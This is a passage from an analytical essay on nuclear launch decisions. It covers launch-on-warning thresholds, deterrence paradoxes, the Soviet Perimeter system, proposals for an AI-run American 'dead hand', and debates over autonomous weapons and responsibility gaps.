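| 999 times W | More than 99.9% |

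If F is 99 times W, an alarm that is 91 per cent likely to be right, like the illustrative crisis alarm earlier, falls well short of justifying a launch. The expected loss from launching would be nearly ten times the expected loss from waiting. By the same formula, an official who would launch on an alarm that is 90 per cent likely to be right has assumed that a mistaken launch is less than nine times as bad as a mistaken wait, and should be able to justify that assumption.

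W covers only what launching immediately would save. It excludes deaths from the incoming attack, because launching will not stop missiles that are already on their way. Counting those deaths would make W enormous and the threshold low. An immediate launch might destroy weapons the enemy has kept in reserve, or preserve silo missiles that could help end the war on better terms. A state with submarines at sea can retaliate without those missiles, so W may be small.

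W, the net number of lives saved by launching during a real attack, may even be negative. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would provoke a response that kills 99 million of the leader's compatriots, and that launching during a real attack would save one million of them by destroying enemy missiles held in reserve. A leader who counts only compatriots would need to be more than 99 per cent certain that the attack was real. But suppose the launch would also kill 30 million people in the attacking country who would survive if the leader waited. For a leader who counts everyone equally, W would be minus 29 million, so waiting would be better even if the attack were certain.

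### Does the benefit belong to the threat or the act?

Supporters of launch on warning could reply that this calculation misses the main benefit. An enemy who expects the silos to be empty when its warheads arrive has less reason to attack. That advantage is real, but it comes from the threat to launch. Once an attack is under way, carrying out the threat can't prevent it. If the alarm is false, there is no attack for a launch to deter.

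The deterrent benefit therefore belongs in a separate calculation about the policy. If a mistaken launch and a real attack would lead to equally destructive wars, then, leaving W aside, launch on warning reduces the expected loss only if it prevents more wars than it starts. If it lowered the chance of an attack by 1 in 10,000 a year but added a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistaken launch, it would make war more likely. Nobody knows the real figures, but a state with secure submarines should expect a smaller benefit, because an enemy already has to fear retaliation from them.

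Separating the threat from the act creates a puzzle of its own, which Kavka explored in 1978. He defined a "special deterrent situation" by four conditions:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in retaliation in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack.
- Having that intention would very probably prevent the attack.
- Both the attack and the retaliation would cause very great harm, but the retaliation would do no more than roughly as much as the attack.
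- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Bluffing would avoid the problem, but Kavka's imaginary nation fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. Kavka derived three paradoxes from these conditions. The first is that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. The second is that a rational and morally good person cannot form that intention, because nobody can rationally intend an act while recognising conclusive reasons against it. The third is that it may therefore be right for good people to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education that makes them vengeful enough to mean the threat. The same reasoning implies that a leader who is already that vengeful should not reform.

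Kavka's first conclusion conflicts with the widely held principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong, which the philosopher Anthony Kenny and others had used to condemn deterrence. Kavka replied that the principle normally holds because an intention matters mainly for the act that follows. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it succeeds, the wrongful act never happens. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, also rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

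### Gauthier's defence and his change of mind

David Gauthier tried to remove the conflict in 1984 by arguing that carrying out the threat could be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the reasoning. On this view, forming the intention to retaliate is rational because it has the best expected result. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so the retaliation must be rational too, even though it will do no good when the time comes.

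MacIntosh reports that Mark Vorobej accepts Gauthier's standard but uses it to argue against him. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but once an attack has happened it is to refrain, so retaliation is no longer rational. If people can rationally intend only rational acts, they could not have rationally intended to retaliate in the first place.

Lewis thought that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating should be judged separately, because they are different acts and one can be right while the other is wrong. He reasoned the same way about the people in the missile fields and submarines. If they had to form that intention to protect their country, they were right to form it, but they are now ready to commit a massacre. Lewis saw no need for a single verdict on them. His answer seems better than Gauthier's, because the benefit of a threat before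 an attack gives nobody a reason to kill people afterwards.

Gauthier later changed his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that people should keep a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. Suppose a farmer promises to help with a neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own. Even after keeping the promise, he is better off than if each had worked alone. But carrying out a threat that has failed usually leaves a person worse off than if he had never made it. A general policy of making threats can still leave someone better off. For example, a firm that always punishes rivals for cutting prices may lose money on one occasion but gain overall.

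Nuclear retaliation does not fit that exception. Gauthier called a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. The harm from a single failure would outweigh all the policy's earlier benefits, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat. Gauthier accepted that this limited his earlier defence of deterrence.

A state might not need a sincere threat to deter an enemy. Lewis pointed out that pretence, fear of uncontrolled rage or uncertainty about what will happen may be enough. He dismissed the paradox as "completely bogus" when philosophers applied it to actual American deterrence. Washington's refusal to say whether it would launch on warning may deter through uncertainty. A president could keep an enemy guessing and still privately resolve to wait. Kavka's worry about leaks would remain, but a leak would reveal only that the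 president meant to wait for confirmation, not that the country would never retaliate.

Even Gauthier's 1984 argument gives little support for launching on an uncertain alarm. It defends retaliation for an attack, and a leader with only a warning doesn't know whether an attack has occurred.

### Calculation, caution and prohibition

The main moral attraction of calculating expected losses is that it treats the victims of both kinds of mistake as equally important. A leader who refuses to compare the risks will still either launch or wait, and somebody will bear the consequences. But the method needs estimates of p, F and W that nobody can check. If F includes even a small chance of extinction, that chance may outweigh everything else in the sum.

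When people cannot measure the probabilities, an alternative is to follow a precautionary rule and avoid the option that could cause an irreparable disaster. The rule is persuasive for launch on warning, because launching on a false alarm could start a nuclear war where there would have been none, while waiting during a real attack mainly reduces the choice of responses. It is less helpful for deterrence as a whole, because keeping nuclear weapons risks an accidental war and giving them up might invite an attack or domination by an armed rival. Kavka's later book extends his assumption to cases in which nobody can calculate reliable expected utilities, so he thought deterrence could still be defended without them.

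On an absolutist view, deliberately killing innocent people is always wrong, whatever the consequences, so the judgment does not depend on estimates. A prohibition that gives way when the stakes are high would protect nobody from nuclear weapons, because the stakes are always high. A fixed rule is also harder to argue away in a crisis, when the data are poor and advisers are frightened. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny considers retaliation morally little better than striking first, because one wrong does not excuse another, and adds that it would not be rational either. But an absolute rule would forbid a strike on civilians even if it were the only way to stop further attacks that would kill many more.

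Kavka tried to accommodate this view by limiting his assumption to cases with only a small risk of committing the forbidden act. He meant the risk of later killing deliberately, which a mild-mannered youth takes by joining a violent gang, rather than the risk of killing by accident, which a driver takes by rushing a patient to hospital too fast. An absolutist who forbids only the act itself could accept a small risk of this kind. But Kavka recognised that some absolutists would reject his argument because they also forbid intending the act or deliberately risking it. The three approaches therefore disagree most about the threat. All three usually favour waiting rather than launching on an uncertain warning, although a leader who calculates could reach a different answer if W were large.

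### Feeling for a million deaths

Whichever approach leaders take, they have to give mass death its proper weight. Human feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing. A person can understand that a million deaths is more than a thousand without feeling that it is much worse. This casts doubt on the common assumption that only a human being can weigh mass death properly.

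*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,957 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States would win. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and save American troops. One group read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and another that it would kill 2 million. The expected number of American deaths without a strike ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number. Participants later chose again, this time with both strikes and the ground war as options.

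| Share choosing a nuclear strike | First told of 100,000 deaths | First told of 2 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No number given for American deaths | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 American deaths expected | 50.0% | 35.9% |
| Overall, first choice | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Overall, with both strikes available | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Raising the number of civilians killed from 100,000 to 2 million reduced overall support by only four percentage points. This is weaker evidence of numbing than it seems, because the percentages don't measure how strongly people objected. Those who opposed killing 100,000 civilians would presumably also oppose killing 2 million, even if they found that far worse. The number of victims also mattered more when 40,000 Americans were at risk.

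A more convincing comparison is between two strikes that would each save 8,000 American lives. The strike that would reduce deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 got less support than the one that would reduce them from 8,000 to none. Saving the same number of people seems to have mattered less when many others would die anyway.

The last row of the table may be the most important for nuclear planning. Some of the rise from 27.6 to 40 per cent is unsurprising, because people who reject killing 2 million may accept killing 100,000. But both groups now had the same three options, and those who had first considered the larger strike were still more likely to choose a nuclear strike. In that group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. One participant described it as "kind of like a bargain". A planner who wanted a president to accept a limited strike could show a much larger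 one first, and software that drafts the options or sets their order could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

The choice also depended on attitudes unrelated to Iran. Slovic and colleagues scored participants on eight opinions they linked to punishment, including support for the death penalty. High scorers were almost five times as likely as low scorers to support a strike. A decision left to human judgement therefore depends on the character of the person making it.

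These results come from members of the public who considered using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. A president advised by experts during a missile warning might respond differently, and Harrington and Downer doubt that cognitive psychology is much use to nuclear strategy. But military experience does not remove emotion. In research described in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 89 per cent of a military sample expected to feel high levels of anger after a major escalation against them, while 29 per cent expected high levels of fear. According to the article, angry leaders are more likely to consider riskier options.

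None of this shows that a machine would decide better. A program can count 2 million deaths as twenty times 100,000, but people still have to decide how much to value foreign civilians, neutral countries and future generations. Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses. They do not propose handing the decision to AI, and they warn that more accurate information from AI will not make leaders give suffering the right weight. The claim that people feel the horror of mass killing is not enough to justify human control. One better argument is that the officers in June 1980 recognised an error that nobody had planned for.

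## Could it be right to let a machine launch?

If a machine could launch nuclear weapons by itself, no officer would be there to recognise such an error. Some strategists have defended the idea anyway, because a leader might not order retaliation. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (National Security Archive, 2009) includes a Soviet general's recollection of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when the time came to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. An enemy who expected such hesitation might doubt that retaliation would follow.

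### How losing a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why giving up a choice can be an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve or crash.

The threat works even if the other driver is not sure about the steering wheel. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point, losing costs 1 point and a crash costs 100. Let p be the chance that the opponent can no longer swerve, and assume that an opponent who still can will do so. The two choices then have these expected values:

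- driving on: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100
- swerving: −p × 1

Driving on is better only if p, the chance that the wheel is gone, is below 1 per cent. A driver who puts it at even 2 per cent should give way.

Schelling also described threats that "leave something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump, the other has little reason to believe it, because both would die. But if the first climber moves closer to the edge, a fall that neither wants becomes more likely, and the second may give in. An automated launch system could work in both ways, since it takes the choice away from the leader and adds a risk of accidents.

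Herman Kahn, who devised the escalation ladder, described an extreme form of automated retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a device deep underground that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If about five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" would be an excellent deterrent in some respects, because it was terrifying and would retaliate whatever anyone said. But he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everyone.

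### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union built something less extreme. Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand, would pass on a launch order if a nuclear attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with people who had designed and operated it, and American officials corroborated the main details. On his account it worked in four steps:

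1. The general staff activated the system by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station monitored its link to the general staff and watched for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link broke and the equipment detected explosions, it put together a launch order and sent it through a buried antenna to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
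4. These rockets took off automatically and flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting signals that launched the nuclear missiles without any action by local crews.

Accounts differ over what people did after the first step. Blair says a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. The blog Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a bunker who could launch only after checking that the system was on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. It adds that the Soviets had planned a version without these officers but decided it was too risky. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine report, describes a single man with a launch button. Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, leaves out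 the human step and has the machine launch every remaining missile.

Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* suggests that the system was automatic or semi-automatic depending on its setting, which would reconcile some of these accounts. Blair's evidence is the closest to first-hand, but the phrase "mechanical procedures" leaves open whether the team could refuse to carry them out. If they could, Perimeter mainly transferred authority from dead leaders to junior officers; otherwise, it was a machine that launched nuclear weapons once the general staff had turned it on.

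The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter, because it required nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact. But those two conditions were not independent. While the system was active, a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could have killed the leaders and broken the link at the same moment. The sensors Blair describes could not have identified who was responsible.

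### The proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. They wrote that new weapons were shortening warning time, and quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile could hit its target six minutes after launch. A president might then not have time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They proposed an AI system that would do all three, using responses the president had approved in advance. They acknowledged that AI often fails, and that a nuclear system could not learn through repeated play, as AI had learned the board game Go. O'Brien replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

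*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) proposed a fuller version. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the choice that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise the launch itself. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy it had been done. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

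The best part of the plan is the preparation. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president who faced a real attack would be responding to one for the first time. A choice made over several days, with time to question the planners, should be better than one made in six minutes. But manual mode would also provide that benefit, as would exercises without any AI.

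In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's design, software would decide whether an attack was happening and which scenario it most resembled. They say the design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the responses. But a president who had approved a response to 300 incoming missiles would not have approved the same response to a false alarm.

They also say that an American dead hand would serve a purpose like that of Perimeter, which they think gave Soviet leaders the confidence to ride out a first strike. This is the strongest argument for Perimeter, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The American system would not provide the same benefit in automatic mode, because it would respond to incoming weapons without waiting for explosions. It would automate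 launch on warning, and the president would turn it on in a crisis, when false alarms may be more common. Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm, but by less if they learned from the same data.

### Do automated threats work?

A state could also use automation to frighten an opponent into giving way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this in three surveys, one of 800 British citizens, one of about 1,060 others, and one of 117 members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version humans kept control of the launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected such an attack. Each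 citizen read one version, and each MP read both.

In the first survey, citizens who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read the other version. In August, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gave a figure of over 13 points from more than 1,000 citizens. MPs were about nine points less likely to support crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, but they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable.

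| Result | Human control | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens strongly opposed to crossing the red line (first survey) | 10.9% | 20% |
| MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed it | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| MPs' estimate of the chance of accidental use if NATO did not cross it | 26.3% | 28.2% |

These effects are modest. In the second survey of citizens, automation did not significantly increase opposition to crossing the line. Among MPs, the nine-point difference comes from dividing answers on a seven-point scale into supporters and everyone else. On the full scale, the difference was 0.18 points. Making the threat explicit seems to have mattered more than automating it. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent when Putin gave only a vague warning, so most of the rise from there to 39.1 per cent came before automation was involved.

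Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs might back down without finding the threat more believable. They may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology and wanted to avoid the worst outcome, or they may have thought an automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The survey did not test either explanation.

The answers about accidents weaken the case further. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that if weapons might go off even when nobody has crossed a red line, the target has little reason to comply. In the first survey, automation raised citizens' estimates of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised their estimates of accidental use by over 13 points if NATO did not. Backing down therefore seemed to remove no more of the danger than it did without automation. The MPs' averages show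 much the same pattern. People who became more willing to retreat may have been reacting more to a frightening situation than to a better reason to comply.

### The appeal of automation in a crisis

Leaders may want to automate launch decisions even if it is a poor idea. Andersen describes a wargame by Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, which different groups played 115 times. The players led a country on the edge of nuclear war, and some learned that the enemy might be able to cut their communications with their own nuclear forces. Some gave officers at the missile sites the authority to launch, while others wanted algorithms to decide when to retaliate. Schneider told Andersen that players turned to algorithms in many games, and that this unsettled her most. She saw "wishful thinking" in it, since leaders might use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain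 the algorithms were.

The game is better evidence that people find automation tempting than that they would choose it. Players rarely explained how their system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. The 580 players included former heads of state and foreign ministers, as Andersen stresses, but also students and people with no nuclear expertise. Automation might not have solved their problem, because an enemy that can block a president's order to the missiles may also be able to block a computer's, unless the computer uses a separate channel like Perimeter's rockets.

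### When nobody can stop the launch

Once a computer can launch weapons, its makers' assumptions become more dangerous. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and that the resulting bias contributed to the war scare of 1983. People read VRYAN's results and could doubt them, but an automated launcher with the same bias could have started a war.

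Hacking becomes more dangerous for the same reason. An intruder who fakes an attack in today's warning system still has to deceive several officers and a president, but with full automation the false warning alone might be enough to trigger a launch. An enemy planning a first strike might instead try to disable the system. Disconnecting the system from the internet would help but not be enough, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed.

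An automated threat can also stay in force after the reason for it has gone. Suppose that Putin's automated system is active when the two sides agree a ceasefire in Estonia, and a NATO pilot who has not heard about the ceasefire fires a missile. A leader could ask what had happened and decide not to retaliate, but a program would follow its rule. An off switch would help if someone used it in time, but it would also weaken the threat, because an enemy who knows that the leader can turn the system off has reason to expect that he will. Designers therefore cannot make the threat fully believable and also keep it under control.

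A state also cannot easily prove that its system exists. It would not show an enemy the source code, which might reveal weaknesses, and it has an incentive to bluff, since a bluff could bring the same benefit without the risk of an accident. Participants in the British surveys read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would have to judge the claim from speeches, spies and intercepted messages. The chicken example suggests that even a small chance that the system is real might make a government back down, but if bluffs worked that well, many states would bluff and governments would learn to ignore them.

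Rivals could also build systems of their own. In a game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still swerve. Michael Klare, a scholar of world security quoted by Andersen, warns of a "flash war", like the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs have helped to cause. One country's software might misread submarine movements and prepare for war, and another's might detect those preparations and respond. The 2010 crash wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes, but the market recovered.

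### Secure forces as an alternative

The main benefit of a dead hand is that retaliation no longer depends on a quick decision. Secure second-strike forces provide the same benefit without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz think strengthening these forces would be the surest way for a nuclear state to avoid being caught by an automated threat, and would also reduce the temptation to automate.

Lowther and McGiffin considered this option in 2019. They suggested putting American land-based missiles on roads and railways to make them hard for an enemy to find, which would require radically changing a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. They also objected that the country would have to accept many deaths in the first strike. That objection is weak, since launching quickly does not stop missiles already on their way. Their worry that the attack might kill the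 leaders who could order retaliation is more serious.

Governments can prepare for losing their leaders in an attack by giving officers authority in advance. Blair reports that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They could use it if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Under both arrangements, an officer might misjudge the situation or act without permission. But an officer can also listen for radio broadcasts, consider who might be responsible, and wait another day. Officers on a submarine that an enemy cannot find have time to do this.

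The argument for automation is stronger for a state without secure forces or a safe place for its leaders. ChinaTalk discussed the claim that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command while the United States does not. It also discussed whether future AI could make submarines much easier to find, which might put more states in this position. But a state that cannot protect its forces may also have poor sensors, which would make an automated system more likely to launch by mistake.

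As with launch on warning, an automated system would reduce the danger only if it prevented more wars than it started by mistake, and no realistic period of safe operation could show that its mistakes were rare enough.

### Is building the machine the wrongful act?

A machine that retaliates automatically seems to avoid Kavka's paradoxes, but it moves the moral problem to the decision to set it up. With the machine in place, nobody has to intend to carry out a pointless retaliation when the time comes, and the leader can remain a decent person who would never order it. But if the retaliation would be wrong, setting up a device to carry it out seems wrong too.

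If a householder rigs a shotgun to fire at anyone who opens the back door, and a burglar's young child opens it and dies, the householder can't excuse himself by saying that he was asleep. He made his decision when he set the trap, even if he put up a warning sign and hoped that no one would try the door. A nuclear dead hand is worse in one respect, because the deaths of innocent people would be an expected result of its working properly.

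A defender could reply that the shotgun protects only property, while the machine might prevent a war that would kill millions. Someone who judges acts by their consequences could justify the machine if it prevented more deaths than it risked, but nobody has the figures to show that it would. Because a false alarm or a terrorist bomb could set it off, its builders would be gambling with the lives of people in a country that might never attack.

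Someone who thinks killing innocent people is always wrong has a further reason to object to the machine. A leader who makes an ordinary nuclear threat can still refuse to carry it out. If nobody can turn the machine off, the leader's last decision is to switch it on, and an attack would then trigger the killing. If the leader can turn it off, leaving it on is a decision he makes again every day.

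The most defensible version would therefore be close to the more cautious descriptions of Perimeter. It would stay off in peacetime, wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, and then give authority to people who could refuse to launch. It is defensible largely because those people, rather than a machine, would make the decision to launch. Such a system might reassure leaders enough to let them wait, though it could still cause a terrible mistake.

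### What if the machine made fewer mistakes?

Leaders make mistakes too, so a machine that made fewer might seem the better choice. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, make a related argument about conventional war. They expect decisions in combat to come up faster than people can consider them. Officers who have to approve each one will fall behind, then cope by approving them in bundles, deferring to the software or changing its settings without permission. The officers would appear to be in control while making the system work less well.

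That argument applies less well to nuclear weapons. A battlefield system may present an officer with thousands of targets, whereas a president faces one decision, or a few. A president also faces time pressure, but a state with secure forces can remove much of it by planning to wait, which an officer in a fast battle often can't do.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using AI only for advice. They cite research in which people saw job applicants as less human after learning that an algorithm had selected them. That finding is a reason to worry about how software affects the people who use it, but it does not show that software would choose better by itself. Compassion is also a problem in a nuclear dead hand. A machine that tried to minimise deaths would usually refuse to retaliate, because retaliation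 would kill millions and bring nobody back, and an enemy who knew this would have no reason to fear it.

Even if a machine judged warnings better than leaders do, that would be a reason to let it block a launch, not to let it order one. Suppose the machine would launch on 1 in 1,000 serious false alarms and a president on 1 in 100. Replacing the president with the machine would make mistaken launches ten times rarer. But requiring both to agree before a launch would cut the rate to 1 in 100,000 if their errors were independent. Even if the president always followed the machine, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, no worse than with the machine alone.

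If a launch requires both a human and the machine to agree, either might block it by mistaking a real attack for a false alarm. That would do little harm to a state that can retaliate later. A hacker might also use the machine's veto to prevent retaliation altogether, so the machine's designers could make the veto expire once nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack.

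## Is a machine's decision to kill wrong in itself, and who answers for it?

Most objections to automated launch would weaken if the machine became reliable enough. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (Robillard, 2017) separates practical worries about these weapons, such as their spread or abuse by states, from the claim that using them is wrong in principle. Philosophers who made that claim mostly had in mind robots that pick out individual soldiers, so their arguments may not apply to a weapon that kills everyone in a city.

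### Dignity

Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a decision to kill is legitimate only if a human makes it. Christof Heyns, a law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, called death by machine an affront to human dignity. Both arguments rest on the idea that someone should at least consider whether a person ought to die, whereas a program that matches a shape to a target category treats the person as an item to process.

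*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus 2022) replies that whoever programs a robot to attack enemy soldiers has already decided that soldiers will die. The robot selects only which ones, and war has always left that largely to chance; an artillery crew firing towards enemy lines, for example, does not choose its victims. A critic could answer that a gunner, unlike a robot, understands what death is, but Leveringhaus doubts that this matters much in modern war, and points to the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw their targets.

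This reply shows that anyone who condemns the robot for violating dignity must also condemn much ordinary shelling and bombing. Both could still be unacceptable, and Leveringhaus admits that the argument could equally lead to pacifism.

Leveringhaus's own objection is more modest. Soldiers with orders to kill sometimes hold their fire out of pity, even when they have a right to shoot, whereas a robot that has selected a target will attack it. Replacing the soldier with a robot therefore removes a chance of mercy. Leveringhaus considers this a real loss, but thinks that saving enough lives could outweigh it.

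### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a different objection in 2015, which *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises in two claims. The first is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules that a program could follow. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing, which would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. A juror who convicts a guilty defendant on a coin toss reaches the correct verdict but still wrongs the defendant, and a robot that kills only legitimate targets might wrong them in the same way.

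Erich Riesen replies in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that this mistakes the weapon for an agent, because people decide beforehand whom it may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Testing can establish whether it carries out those judgements reliably. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also calls it incoherent to imagine a weapon that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them.

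Riesen's reply works well for weapons with narrow instructions, since nobody expects a torpedo to have good motives. It works less well when the instructions leave a lot open, because then people haven't made the judgement that the weapon is supposed to carry out. One example is Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software decides whether an attack is happening.

### Could accurate weapons be morally required?

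Riesen also argues that states may have a duty to develop autonomous weapons. Strawser had defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and guilt. If autonomous weapons obeyed the laws of war as well as human-controlled ones do on average, a state would have strong reasons to use them. They might also spare enemies and civilians, because a robot has no life to protect and can wait until it is surer of its target.

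Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, agrees that refusing a better weapon is not morally innocent, because a commander who rejects a more precise system to avoid moral discomfort accepts deaths he could have prevented. Even Robert Sparrow, one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons, argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged.

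### From robots to nuclear weapons

A president who orders a nuclear strike on a city does not consider whether each victim should die. If it is an indignity to be killed without anyone having considered this, the victims suffer it whether a president or a program orders the launch. Sparrow (2007) had already suggested in *Killer Robots* that part of what is wrong with weapons of mass destruction is that nobody takes responsibility for who dies. The dignity objection is therefore a reason to condemn nuclear attacks on cities, but it adds little to the case against automating them.

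The argument from accuracy doesn't support automated launch either. Better targeting software might spare bystanders on a battlefield, but no software can prevent a nuclear warhead detonated over a city from killing civilians. Removing the launch crews also wouldn't protect them from enemy fire. It might spare them guilt, but the prospect of guilt gives an officer a reason to question a strange order.

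However, accuracy could save many lives in systems that warn of attack. If a program produced fewer false alarms without missing more attacks, a government that refused to use it would be exposing people to needless danger. Any government using it would still have to make sure that officers did not stop checking its output because it was usually right.

Leveringhaus's argument about mercy is stronger for nuclear weapons. A soldier who holds fire may save a few lives, while a leader who refuses to launch could save millions. If retaliation would no longer achieve anything, refusing may be a duty as well as an act of pity. This is a reason to keep someone in the process who can refuse, even if that person's feelings about mass death are unreliable.

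### How a responsibility gap could arise

The remaining objection of principle is that machines make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its name. It runs as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual for an ordinary machine tells the operator what it will do, and so gives the operator control. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
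3. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, and if it uses a neural network, nobody can simply read off what it has learned.
4. The maker can then no longer predict what the machine will do, and the manual can't tell the operator.
5. When the machine causes harm, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

Matthias imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot eliminate errors without stopping it from learning. Matthias thought society was unlikely to give up such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

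Sparrow considers this gap in responsibility intolerable in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they do not control what it learns. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose this target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because respect for the enemy requires at least that. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to answer for what they do.

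Sparrow's argument is weakest on the commander. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the officer knew the risk. Leveringhaus thinks the same is true of someone who releases an unpredictable robot. That person has chosen to endanger everyone nearby, and is reckless if the danger is unreasonable, even without foreseeing who will die. Sparrow would reply that the robot's own choice comes between the order and the deaths. But he leaves the nature of that choice "somewhat mysterious", so it is a weak reason to excuse the officer.

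Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject the idea of a responsibility gap as incoherent and would rather study "control gaps", mismatches between the control an agent has and the control it ought to have. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* presents a harder case for critics of the idea, in which everyone involved takes reasonable care to foresee failures and the weapon still carries out an unlawful attack.

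Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, and notes that society spreads the cost of such losses through taxes and insurance. No insurance could cover a mistaken nuclear launch. Because the harm would be so great, it would be negligent to take only the precautions for a nuclear warning system that are reasonable for a lift or a rover. This higher standard makes it less likely that a mistaken launch would be nobody's fault, though it still could be.

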